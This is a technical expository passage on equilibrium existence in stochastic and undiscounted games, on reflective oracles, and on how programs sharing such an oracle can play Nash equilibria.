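It is, however, a limit of approximate equilibria. If the agents follow the alternating policies in the n-round game, the only mistake is in the last round. The agent that may concede there stays with probability 17/36, and if it stays, it loses 1 with no later round to make up for it. Conceding for certain would gain it at most 17/36 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, measured from the start of the game, which is less than 0.005 when n = 45.

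Fudenberg and Levine turn this into a general method in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria of Finite- and Infinite-Horizon Games* (1983). They show that subgame perfect equilibria of the unlimited game are limits of subgame perfect ε-equilibria of finite-horizon games, as the horizon grows and ε shrinks. In *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (1986), they give a necessary and sufficient condition for such limits when the simpler games restrict the players' strategies in ways other than shortening the horizon.

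Whether a policy counts as ε-optimal depends on when the loss is measured. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, require each action to be within ε of the best one when the player takes it. The alternating policies fail this stricter test in every shortened game if ε is below 17/36, because the loss in the last round is not small when measured just before it occurs.

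The fixed-point proof handles all rounds at once and extends directly to policies that depend only on a current state. The proof by finite games uses simpler tools, and with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem it can also establish uniqueness. If the ε-equilibria of the shortened games all converge to a single profile as the horizon grows and ε shrinks, the unlimited game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. Neither proof gives a practical way to find an equilibrium, since compactness only guarantees that a convergent subsequence exists. *Costly Comparison and Informational Inertia* (2025), which uses finite approximations for a game with countably many states, notes that the argument neither computes the equilibrium nor shows that it is unique.

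### Policies that depend only on a state

Often most of the history is irrelevant. In a stochastic game, the probabilities of the next state and the rewards depend only on the current state and the agents' actions. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state. The concession game has a single state while it is running, so its stationary policies are the constant probabilities.

Shapley introduced this model in *Stochastic Games* (1953) for two players with opposite interests. Instead of discounting, he assumed that the game stops in every round with probability at least s, where s > 0. If no payoff is larger than M, the expected total is then at most M/s, as the lecture notes *Shapley’s Stochastic Games* explain. Discounting with γ = 0.9 is equivalent to a probability of 0.1 that the game stops after each round.

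A good example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman describe it as a guessing game in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*. In each round, agent 1 hides one or two pebbles and agent 2 guesses how many. Let agent 1's reward be 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let agent 2 try to minimize it. Once agent 1 hides one pebble, both agents' choices in that round are repeated for ever.

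| | Agent 2 guesses one | Agent 2 guesses two |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hides one** | 0 in this and every later round | 1 in this and every later round |
| **Agent 1 hides two** | 1; play continues | 0; play continues |

Suppose γ = 0.9 and values are multiplied by 0.1, so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1. Let v be an estimate of the value of the running game. Hiding one pebble is worth 0 if agent 2 guesses one and 1 if it guesses two. Hiding two is worth 0.1 + 0.9v if agent 2 guesses one and 0.9v if it guesses two. If agent 1 hides one pebble with probability 1/11, its expected value is (1 + 9v)/11 whichever number agent 2 guesses. By the standard minimax calculation, agent 2 can hold agent 1 to that amount.

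This gives an improved guess, (1 + 9v)/11. If we start with v = 0, the next three guesses are about 0.09, 0.17 and 0.23. Each step multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 9/11, so the guesses converge to 1/2, which is the value of the game.

The same procedure works for any finite number of states. We guess a value for each state, solve the resulting single-round games and use their values as new guesses. If the old guesses change by at most some amount, the new ones change by at most γ times that amount, so the procedure is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. Sorin shows that the values at this fixed point are the true values, and that each player can guarantee them by playing an optimal single-round strategy in every state.

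When the agents' interests aren't opposed, a single-round game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so this procedure no longer gives definite new guesses. Two 1964 papers, published consecutively in the same journal, solve the problem with fixed-point theorems.

Fink's *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964) still uses a contraction, but only to find the best values that each agent can achieve against fixed stationary policies of the others. It then maps each profile to the profiles whose choices achieve these values in every state, and applies Kakutani's theorem to this map. Takahashi's *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964) uses a fixed point that includes both policies and values. Because it allows infinitely many actions, it uses Fan and Glicksberg's theorem. It requires the set of actions to be compact and the payoffs and transition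 probabilities to be continuous.

By the one-shot deviation principle, each agent's policy in such an equilibrium is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history. An agent gains nothing from a longer memory as long as the others' policies are stationary. There may still be non-stationary solutions, like the alternating one.

On his last page, Fink notes that his results also hold for countably many states if costs are bounded. Under perfect monitoring, we can treat every history as a separate state. Each policy is then stationary, so the existence theorem for policies over unlimited time is a special case of Fink's remark.

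### Uncountably many states

Stationary equilibria may not exist if the state can be any number in an interval, as in many economic models of wealth or natural resources. Part of the difficulty is that it is hard to have both compactness and continuity. Suppose two agents want to show the same side of a coin in every state between 0 and 1. Both divide the interval into many short pieces and show heads and tails on alternate pieces, so they always match. As the pieces get shorter, each agent shows heads half the time in every neighbourhood, which suggests that in the limit both randomize evenly. But they would then match only half the time, so their payoffs would not be continuous.

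*Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) constructs a game without even an approximate stationary equilibrium. The state includes an infinite list of plus and minus signs, and each move deletes the first sign. The agents move one after another and choose left or right. Each agent wants to match the next agent's choice if the first sign is a plus, and to choose the opposite if it is a minus. There are finitely many agents, but each waits so long for its next turn that discounting makes that turn negligible.

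Suppose no agent randomizes. If we change any one sign in the list, the agent whose list starts with that sign reverses its choice, so the agent before it does too, and so on back to the current agent. The current agent's choice therefore depends on every sign in an infinite list.

Policies have to be measurable, which roughly means regular enough for expected rewards to make sense. We can predict the choices of any measurable policy, with as little error as we like, from a long enough initial part of the list. But changing the first sign after that part reverses the choice, and that sign is equally likely to be a plus or a minus, so every such prediction is wrong half the time. No measurable policy can therefore satisfy the condition. Randomizing doesn't help, because Levy designs the payoffs so that, whatever the next agent does, the agent before it strictly prefers one action in at least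 one of the two states that could have led to the next agent's state.

From any one starting list, the agents can reach only countably many states, so Fink's result gives a stationary equilibrium for that start. No single measurable rule works for all starting lists. Solutions that depend on the history also exist, by a theorem of Jean-François Mertens and T. Parthasarathy.

Economists often assume that noise spreads the next state over a continuous range, with a probability density relative to one fixed distribution. Levy notes that stationary ε-equilibria always exist under this assumption. His paper also gave an example of a game with no exact stationary equilibrium, but Andrew McLennan found an error in it. *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) replaced the example with a new game that has no stationary equilibrium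 for any discount factor.

The new game has eight agents and states between 0 and 1. From state t it moves to a random state between t and 1, or ends. Expected future rewards are therefore averages over the states above t, so they vary smoothly with t almost everywhere. Current rewards, however, depend on a function as jagged as the path of a particle in Brownian motion. Two agents could be indifferent only where the smooth function and the jagged one coincide, which is almost nowhere. Levy and McLennan show that wherever these two agents are not indifferent, the other agents' best responses would make a certain sum of squares negative, which is impossible.

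### Games without discounting

Some agents may care about their average reward over unlimited time. Letting γ approach 1 does not always give a solution for them, as the Big Match shows. Agent 1's optimal probability of hiding one pebble is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 for γ = 0.9 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99. In the limit, agent 1 never hides one pebble, so agent 2 can hold agent 1's average reward to 0 by always guessing two.

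Agent 2 can still hold the average to 1/2 by tossing a coin in every round, but no policy of agent 1 guarantees 1/2. If the policy never hides one pebble, agent 2 can always guess two. Otherwise, after some sequence of guesses, agent 1 hides one pebble for the first time with positive probability x. Agent 2 can make these guesses, then guess one, and toss a coin from then on. Agent 1 then gets 0 forever with probability x and averages 1/2 otherwise, so its expected average is (1 − x)/2.

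In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved that agent 1 can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as it likes. In the version that *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) presents, agent 1 hides one pebble with probability

1/(m + M + 1)²,

where m is the number of rounds it has won minus the number it has lost, and M is a large whole number. If agent 2 often guesses two, agent 1 loses rounds, m falls and agent 1 becomes more likely to hide one pebble, which would win for ever against that guess. If agent 2 often guesses one, agent 1 wins rounds and has less reason to take the risk.

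The policy has to use the history of play. Suppose the probability of hiding one pebble depends only on the number of the round. If these probabilities sum to infinity, agent 2 can always guess one, and agent 1 will eventually hide one pebble and get 0 for ever. If the sum is finite, agent 2 can guess one until the sum of the remaining probabilities is negligible, and guess two from then on. In both cases the policy guarantees agent 1 only 0. Hansen and colleagues note that the same is true of policies with a finite memory and no clock.

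The Big Match therefore has a value but no mutually optimal policies. In an equilibrium, agent 1 would average 1/2 and agent 2 could not lower that average, so agent 1's policy would guarantee 1/2, which no policy does. The game does have ε-equilibria for every ε above 0, so researchers ask whether ε-equilibria exist in general.

Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite stochastic game between two players with opposite interests has a value of this kind. In 2000 Nicolas Vieille proved that every finite two-player stochastic game has approximate equilibria, whatever the players' interests. Whether this holds for three or more players is still open. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, calls this a foundational problem of game theory.

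Existence has been proved only in some cases. In 1999 Eilon Solan proved it for three-player absorbing games, in which play can leave only one state. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, prove it for some absorbing games with any number of players. In these games, players receive nothing until the game ends and a positive payoff when it does. The proof also needs a condition on the combinations of actions that let the game continue. If we link every two such combinations that differ in only one player's action, they fall into connected groups. None of these groups may be a rectangle, meaning all combinations of some set of actions for each player. For example, suppose two players each have two actions, and the game can end only if both choose their second action. The other three combinations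 form a single L-shaped group, so the theorem applies. If the game continues only when everyone chooses to stay, that single combination counts as a rectangle, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The problem also matters for agents that do discount, if they don't know one another's discount factors exactly. Neyman considers all ways of weighting rewards in which later rounds never count more than earlier ones, and asks whether agents with slightly uncertain weights have policies that remain approximately optimal, with nearly the same payoffs, for all weights within the margin of error. In a finite game, such policies exist for every degree of approximation exactly when the problem without discounting has a solution. Neyman also shows that they always exist if a mediator can send the agents private recommendations during the game.

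### Agents with different information

If agents have private percepts or can't see one another's actions, they don't share a history, but an equilibrium still exists under discounting. A deterministic policy chooses one action for each of an agent's own histories. These policies form a compact set and expected rewards are continuous, so we can treat each policy as a single action and apply Glicksberg's theorem for games with infinitely many actions. In the resulting equilibrium, each agent draws a whole policy at random before the game starts. The sets of best responses are convex because averaging two such random draws means tossing a coin to choose between them.

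Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that an agent that remembers its own history can achieve the same result by randomizing separately at each history. This turns the random draw into a policy in the usual sense.

However, these policies are best responses only from the start of the game, and they may prescribe bad choices after histories that never occur. After such a history, the probabilities of what the others have seen are undefined, so the single-round games in the definition of B have no definite payoffs.

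If every agent must choose each action with probability at least ε, this problem disappears and the fixed-point argument works again. As ε goes to zero, some subsequence of the policies and beliefs converges at every history. Its limit is a sequential equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal after every history given that agent's beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine extend their theorem about finite horizons to sequential equilibria.

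## Programs that predict one another: reflective oracles

The existence theorems cover all mathematical policies, including those that no program can carry out. A program is a finite text, so we can number all possible programs. But even with only two actions, there are as many deterministic policies as infinite sequences of zeros and ones, which we cannot number. A game could therefore have mutually optimal policies that no programs can follow. Even if suitable programs exist, an agent that is itself a program still has to predict what the other programs will do.

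### Simulation and contradiction

Suppose two programs play matching pennies with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. A theorem by Stephen Kleene shows that such pairs exist. If each program tries to predict the other in the obvious way, by running its code, they simulate each other forever and neither ever chooses heads or tails. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by considering what the opponent expects him to think.

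Random stopping, as in Oesterheld's program, ends the regress, but it gives each program only a sample of the other's behaviour. A best response depends on the exact probabilities of the other's actions.

No deterministic method can correctly predict the output of every program, even if it doesn't use simulation. Suppose a program P could read any program's source code and always determine correctly whether that program will output 1 or 0. We could then write a program D that runs P on D's own code and outputs the opposite of P's prediction, so P would be wrong about D, however P works. This is a diagonal argument, which Alan Turing also used in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt.

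If two deterministic programs played matching pennies and each predicted the other correctly, a similar contradiction would follow, because the game has no equilibrium without randomization. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors and compares it to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, imagined machines exchanging complete descriptions of themselves before they play. A universal machine, which can run any other machine from its description, can predict its opponent, but it can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game" (quoted in Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015, *Reflective Oracles*). Binmore argues that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

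A program can predict more if it has an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in a single step. A halting oracle determines whether an ordinary program, meaning one without an oracle, will ever halt. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program by checking that it halts and then running it. But if both players have the halting oracle, neither is an ordinary program, so the oracle's answers don't cover them. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use the halting oracle, but not programs that use the stronger oracle. However strong the oracle, a program that uses it can predict programs at lower levels but not other programs that use the same oracle.

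*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same problem in the theory of prediction. For any deterministic oracle, we can define a class of hypotheses and a predictor that does almost as well as every hypothesis in the class, but the oracle can't compute this predictor's probabilities. The next stronger oracle can, but it also defines a larger class, and it can't compute the best predictor for that class.

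Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this hierarchy with a single oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. A deterministic oracle of this kind is impossible, because a program could query it about the program's own output and then output the opposite. Their oracle therefore randomizes some of its answers.

### The definition

The programs in this construction can toss coins, with any rational probability of heads, and can call the oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and it means "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" For now, suppose that M halts with probability 1 and always outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it answers every such question as follows:

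| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| greater than p | always yes |
| less than p | always no |
| equal to p | yes or no, with any probabilities |

If M calls the oracle, its output probability depends on the oracle's answers. The definition is therefore circular in the same way as that of mutually optimal policies. We can use it to test a given oracle, but not to construct one. Separate calls are independent, even when the question is the same, so an oracle is just a list that gives the probability of a yes for every question.

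The oracle only makes comparisons, but a program can use them to find M's output probability to any accuracy by repeatedly halving an interval. If the probability is 0.3, the oracle answers no at 1/2, yes at 1/4 and no at 3/8, which places it between 1/4 and 3/8. If the probability is exactly 1/4, the oracle may answer either way at 1/4, but the search still converges to 1/4 because both possible remaining intervals have it as an endpoint. However, the program can never establish that the probability is exactly 1/4.

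This is why the diagonal argument does not rule out the oracle. Let L be a program that asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to say yes, and x would be 1. If x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always have to say no, and x would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so every reflective oracle must answer yes with probability 1/2, as Leike and colleagues point out. L then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the definition permits either answer.

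The same reasoning applies to other thresholds. If L queries the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.7, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.3, and L outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

Suppose that a program copies the answer instead of reversing it, so that it outputs 1 with probability x. At the threshold 1/2, x can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and a reflective oracle exists for each value. If programs consulted different oracles, one oracle might predict an output of 1 while another predicted 0. All the programs therefore have to consult the same oracle, which is a strong assumption about agents.

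### Programs that may never halt

No program can check in general whether another program will halt, so an oracle that accepts questions about all programs is useful. Under the extended definition, the oracle must answer yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p.

For example, suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. Leike and colleagues allow any answers between these numbers. Kusum's stricter definition requires a cutoff q between 0.3 and 0.5. The oracle answers yes for every p below q and no for every p above q, and may randomize only at q. If q = 0.42, the oracle in effect splits the 0.2 probability of running forever, assigning 0.12 to the output 1 and 0.08 to the output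 0. A program that searches for M's probability of outputting 1 by halving intervals will find 0.42.

No oracle can answer correctly for every program M if p is always compared with the actual probability that M outputs 1, ignoring the missing probability. Let S be a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about whether S outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 as soon as the answer is no. If there is any chance of a no, S eventually gets one, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 and the answer should always be yes. But if the answer is always yes, S never outputs anything, and the answer should be no. The extended definition avoids this contradiction because it lets the oracle always answer yes and assign all of S's missing probability to the output 1.

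### Why a reflective oracle exists

Applying Kakutani's theorem to the oracle's answers alone does not prove that a reflective oracle exists. We would start with any list of answers, calculate how often each program outputs 1 with these answers, and find the answers that the resulting probabilities permit. This fails because the output probabilities can jump when the answers change slightly. For example, the program S outputs 1 with probability 1 if the chance of a yes is less than 1, but with probability 0 if the answer is always yes.

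Fallenstein and colleagues solve this by treating the output probabilities as additional unknowns and relating each one only to the next step of the computation. They count a program partway through a run, together with its memory contents, as a separate program. For every program M, let e(M) be a number between 0 and 1, and let a(M, p) be the probability of a yes to the question (M, p). Together these numbers form a point in a product of countably many intervals, which is convex and, like the set of policies, compact.

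The map takes each point (e, a) to the set of all points (e′, a′) that satisfy the following rules:

| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| question (M, p) | a′(M, p) is 1 if e(M) > p, 0 if e(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if e(M) = p |
| M halts at the next step with output 0 or 1 | e′(M) is that output |
| M halts with any other output | e′(M) is any number from 0 to 1 |
| M becomes N at the next step | e′(M) = e(N) |
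| M tosses a coin and becomes N with probability r, and N′ otherwise | e′(M) = r × e(N) + (1 − r) × e(N′) |
| M asks the question (K, p) and becomes N after a yes, and N′ after a no | e′(M) = a(K, p) × e(N) + (1 − a(K, p)) × e(N′) |

Each rule either fixes a number or allows an interval, so the set of outputs is nonempty and convex. The graph is closed because the formulas for e′ are continuous and the rule for a′ works like a best response. If e(M) > p in the limit of a sequence, then e(M) > p for all sufficiently late terms, so a′(M, p) is 1 for those terms and also in the limit. The infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem therefore gives a point that belongs to its own output set.

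We still have to show that the answers at this fixed point are reflective. Each e(M) is now an average of the values for the programs that M can become one step later. If we follow these averages for T steps, every run that has output 1 contributes its full probability, every run that has output 0 contributes nothing, and every other run contributes something between the two. So e(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. Letting T grow, we get

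P(M outputs 1) ≤ e(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

So e(M) is a valid cutoff, and the rule for a′ makes the oracle return yes below it and no above it.

For the program S, the fixed point must satisfy e(S) = x × e(S) + (1 − x), where x is the probability of a yes. If x were less than 1, e(S) would be 1, and the oracle would always have to say yes, contradicting x < 1. So x = 1, and the equation becomes e(S) = e(S), which is true for every number. The rule for answers then requires only that e(S) is at least 1/2.

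As in Nash's proofs, applying the map repeatedly doesn't generally lead to a fixed point. For the liar program L, if the oracle starts by always answering yes, its answer keeps switching between yes with probability 1 and no with probability 1.

### An oracle from a Nash equilibrium

Nash's theorem is enough to prove that reflective answers exist for some finite sets of questions. Suppose there are n questions, and each program in them calls the oracle at most B times, only on questions from the same set. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give reflective answers to all n questions. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1.

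Each question (M, p) has one main player, and the probability that this player chooses 1 is the probability that the oracle answers yes. Action 0 has a payoff of p, and action 1 has an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. The main player therefore chooses 1 if that probability is greater than p, chooses 0 if it is less, and can randomize if the two are equal. These same conditions on the oracle's answers define a reflective oracle.

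The difficulty is giving action 1 the right payoff when a program repeats an oracle query. For example, let C be a program that queries the oracle twice about whether C outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. C outputs 0 if both answers are yes, and 1 otherwise. If each answer is independently yes with probability x, C outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². But the main player chooses only one action, which can't represent two independent answers.

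The game therefore has B copy players for each main player. Each copy has to choose 1 with the same probability as its main player, but independently. To ensure this, each copy plays a version of matching pennies against an auxiliary player. The copy gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy's does not.

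Let the main player choose 1 with probability x and the copy choose 1 with probability y. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is x(1 − y) from action 1 and (1 − x)y from action 0, a difference of x − y. If y were less than x, the auxiliary player would choose 1 and the copy would match it, so y would be 1, which cannot be less than x. If y were greater than x, both would choose 0, so y would be 0, which cannot be greater than x. Therefore y = x in every equilibrium.

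For the program C, n = 1 and B = 2, so the game has five players. The main player gets 1/2 from action 0. From action 1 it gets 0 if both copies choose 1, and 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, 1 − x² = 1/2, where x is the probability of choosing 1, so x = 1/√2. The oracle therefore answers yes about 71 percent of the time, and C outputs 1 exactly half the time. The example shows that the oracle may need irrational probabilities even if every threshold is rational.

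Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find reflective answers to such a set of questions. The construction doesn't cover programs like S, which may call the oracle any number of times.

### Approximating an oracle for all questions

The general existence proof doesn't show how to compute the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce, for each answer probability, a sequence of guesses that converges to the correct value. In general, we can't know how close the current guess is. Halting is also limit computable. We can guess that a program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once, but if it hasn't changed yet, we don't know whether it will.

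The algorithm lists all possible questions in some order and works with finite tables, which Leike and colleagues call partial oracles. A table at level k gives each of the first k questions a value, which must be a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a table, the algorithm runs the programs in these questions, using the table in place of the oracle, but with three restrictions:

- Each run stops after k steps.
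- A run stops if it asks a question that isn't in the table.
- If a run asks a question with the value v, it gets a yes with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and a no with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, or 0 if the formula is negative. Otherwise it stops.

The third restriction allows for rounding errors. If the table is a rounded version of a reflective oracle, the restricted runs are never more likely than the real program to produce a given output.

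A table fails the test if some program outputs 1 with probability greater than its threshold p but the table's value for it isn't 1, or outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p but the value isn't 0. The test takes finite time because only finitely many sequences of coin tosses and answers are possible in k steps.

A table at level k + 1 extends a table at level k if none of the first k values changes by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The algorithm starts with a table at level 1 that passes the test, looks for an extension that passes, then for an extension of that one, and so on. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different table at an earlier level.

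Suppose the first question on the list is the liar program's question about itself, with threshold 1/2, and the program takes three steps to produce an output. At levels 1 and 2, the runs stop before the program outputs anything, so every value passes. At each level k from 3 on, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, so any v below 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ fails. Similarly, any v above 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ fails.

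| Level | Values that pass | Choice if the algorithm tries lower values first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 0, later 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 7/16, 1/2, 9/16 | 7/16 |

The algorithm first chooses 0 at level 2. The value can then rise to at most 1/8 at level 3, which fails, so the algorithm returns to level 2 and chooses 1/4. After that it can continue with 3/8, 7/16, 15/32 and so on, which converge to 1/2.

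The algorithm never runs out of tables, because the fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ at each level k gives a sequence of tables that all pass and that extend one another. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm can return to it only finitely often, and the table at that level eventually stops changing. The values for each question converge as the level increases, because the changes after level k add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ.

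The limit is a reflective oracle because the restrictions have less effect as the level rises. If a program's unrestricted run outputs 1 with probability greater than p, its restricted runs also do so from some level on, and the table must then give the question the value 1. This argument requires that a program's output probabilities in the restricted runs never fall from one level to the next. The 2016 proof by Leike and colleagues doesn't ensure this, because it subtracts only 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ in the third restriction. A value can fall by 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ between levels, while the amount subtracted shrinks by only 2⁻ᵏ⁻². Wyeth and colleagues repair the proof by subtracting 2⁻ᵏ instead.

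The algorithm has no practical use. Level 10 already has more than 10³⁰ possible tables, and if a program takes a million steps to produce an output, that output can't be used to rule out a wrong table before level one million.

### Why the oracle is neither computable nor a halting oracle

No reflective oracle is computable. To prove this, suppose an ordinary program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy. We could then write a program D that estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle says yes when asked whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. D outputs 0 if the estimate is greater than 1/2, and 1 otherwise. D uses no randomness, so its output is always the same. If that output is 1, the oracle always says yes, so the estimate is at least 2/3 and D outputs 0, which is a contradiction. If the output is 0, the oracle always says no,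 so the estimate is at most 1/3 and D outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.

The liar program L doesn't cause this contradiction because it gets only one random answer, whereas D calculates the probability of that answer. A program can estimate the probability by calling the oracle many times, but the estimate is still random. For example, if a program calls the oracle 101 times with the liar's question about itself and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, the oracle can still return yes with probability 1/2, and the program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

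The obvious way to use a reflective oracle to test whether a program K halts doesn't work. We could write a program that runs K and then outputs 1, and ask the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If K halts, the oracle must answer yes. If K never halts, the program outputs nothing and the oracle can give either answer, so a yes doesn't tell us whether K halts.

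Leike and colleagues prove that no other method works for all reflective oracles. Suppose some program could use any reflective oracle to determine whether an ordinary program halts, and was right more than half the time in every case. Querying the oracle about the first program, with threshold 1/2, would then give the right answer with certainty. In particular, this would work with the limit-computable oracle, so we could also tell when that oracle's guesses have settled. We would write a program that searches for a later guess that differs from the current one by more than 1/10 and halts if it finds one. If this program never halts, the current guess is within 1/10 of the correct value. D could therefore calculate the probability it needs, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

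Some reflective oracles, however, determine whether programs halt. Wyeth and colleagues show that if a program never halts, we can assign its missing probability any way we like and still find a reflective oracle that agrees. Let Z be a program that reads a number n and then runs forever. Some reflective oracle assigns all of Z's missing probability to the output 1 if the nth ordinary program halts, and to 0 if it doesn't. We can therefore find out whether the nth program halts by querying this oracle about Z. By the argument above, such an oracle can't be limit computable. Its extra power comes from how it fills in missing probabilities, and programs don't need that power to predict one another.

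### More than two outputs

The definitions so far cover programs that output 0 or 1, but an agent may have more than two actions. One solution is to encode each action as a sequence of zeros and ones. Wyeth and colleagues instead define a reflective oracle for any finite set of output symbols. A question also specifies a symbol, and each symbol has its own cutoff.

Wyeth and colleagues require the cutoffs for a program's possible output symbols to add up to 1, so that they form a probability distribution. Applying the earlier definition to each symbol separately doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a program outputs each of three symbols with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.4. Each cutoff could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, so the three could add up to as much as 1.8. With the added requirement, they could be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, or 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

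The existence proof needs only a small change. Each number e(M) becomes a list of probabilities that add up to 1, with one probability for each symbol. These lists form a simplex, and the averages in the rules for e′ stay inside it.

The limit-computable version also needs a stricter test for the finite tables. For each program and symbol, the values can't increase as the threshold p rises, and at most one of them can be strictly between 0 and 1. For each program, the highest threshold with the value 1, summed over the symbols, must be at most 1, and the lowest threshold with the value 0, summed the same way, must be at least 1. As the tables include more thresholds, these two sums approach each other, so the cutoffs where the values drop from 1 to 0 add up to exactly 1 in the limit.

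A game may also give each agent a different set of actions, and the environment outputs percepts rather than actions. If each set of symbols had its own oracle, each oracle would have to answer questions about programs that use the others, so Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle whose cutoffs add up to 1 within each set. If a program outputs a symbol from the wrong set, the oracle treats the probability of that output as missing, as if the program had never halted.

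## Computing mutually optimal policies with a shared oracle

Several programs with access to the same reflective oracle can be mutually optimal even though each has to predict the others. The construction covers every computable game but is easiest to follow when each agent makes only one choice.

### One choice

Fallenstein and colleagues treat an agent as an ordinary part of its environment, whereas game theory normally lists the players separately from everything else. One program simulates the whole environment, including the agent, and outputs what happens. To evaluate an action, the agent considers a version of this program in which that action replaces the agent's own output.

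Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) on a scale from 0 to 1. If the environment contains similar agents, a simulation could go on forever, so the agent uses the oracle instead. Let E be a program that simulates the environment once with each action, and then outputs 1 with probability

(utility from action 1 − utility from action 0 + 1)/2

and 0 otherwise. Over all possible runs, E outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. This is greater than 1/2 if action 1 is better and less than 1/2 if action 0 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 after a yes and action 0 after a no.

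For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If utility is the amount divided by 20, then E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle must answer no, so the agent takes the $20. If both actions paid the same amount, E would output 1 with probability exactly 0.5. The oracle could then give either answer, and the agent would receive the same amount either way.

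The agent calls the oracle once and then acts, without ever running E. It therefore always halts, so other programs can safely run it as part of a simulation.

### Consistent answers and Nash equilibria

When there are several agents, each has its own comparison program, which runs the other agents' programs to obtain their actions. Each of those programs queries the oracle about its own comparison program, so the oracle's answers depend on one another.

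In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads. Agent 1 shows heads with probability x and agent 2 with probability y, and these are also the probabilities that the oracle answers yes to their questions. Agent 1 wins with probability y if it shows heads and 1 − y if it shows tails. Its comparison program therefore outputs 1 with probability

(y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y.

A reflective oracle must have x = 1 if y is above 1/2 and x = 0 if y is below 1/2, which is agent 1's best-response rule. Agent 2 wants the coins to differ, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and the oracle's answers to agent 2 must likewise follow agent 2's best-response rule. Both rules hold only when x and y are both 1/2.

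Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents with two actions each, the oracle's answers to the agents' questions are consistent with the definition of a reflective oracle exactly when the agents play a Nash equilibrium. The definition requires the oracle to answer yes with certainty if action 1 is better and no with certainty if action 0 is better, and permits any answer if they are equally good. Similarly, an agent playing a best response must take the better action if there is one, and may choose between the actions with any probability if they are equally good.

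Every reflective oracle therefore gives a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if payoffs are rational numbers, every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. We can use the equilibrium probabilities as the answers to the agents' questions, and these answers are already consistent because the comparison programs only use the oracle to ask about one another. The existence proof for reflective oracles still works if we hold these answers fixed and solve for the others. So the same programs can play different equilibria with different oracles.

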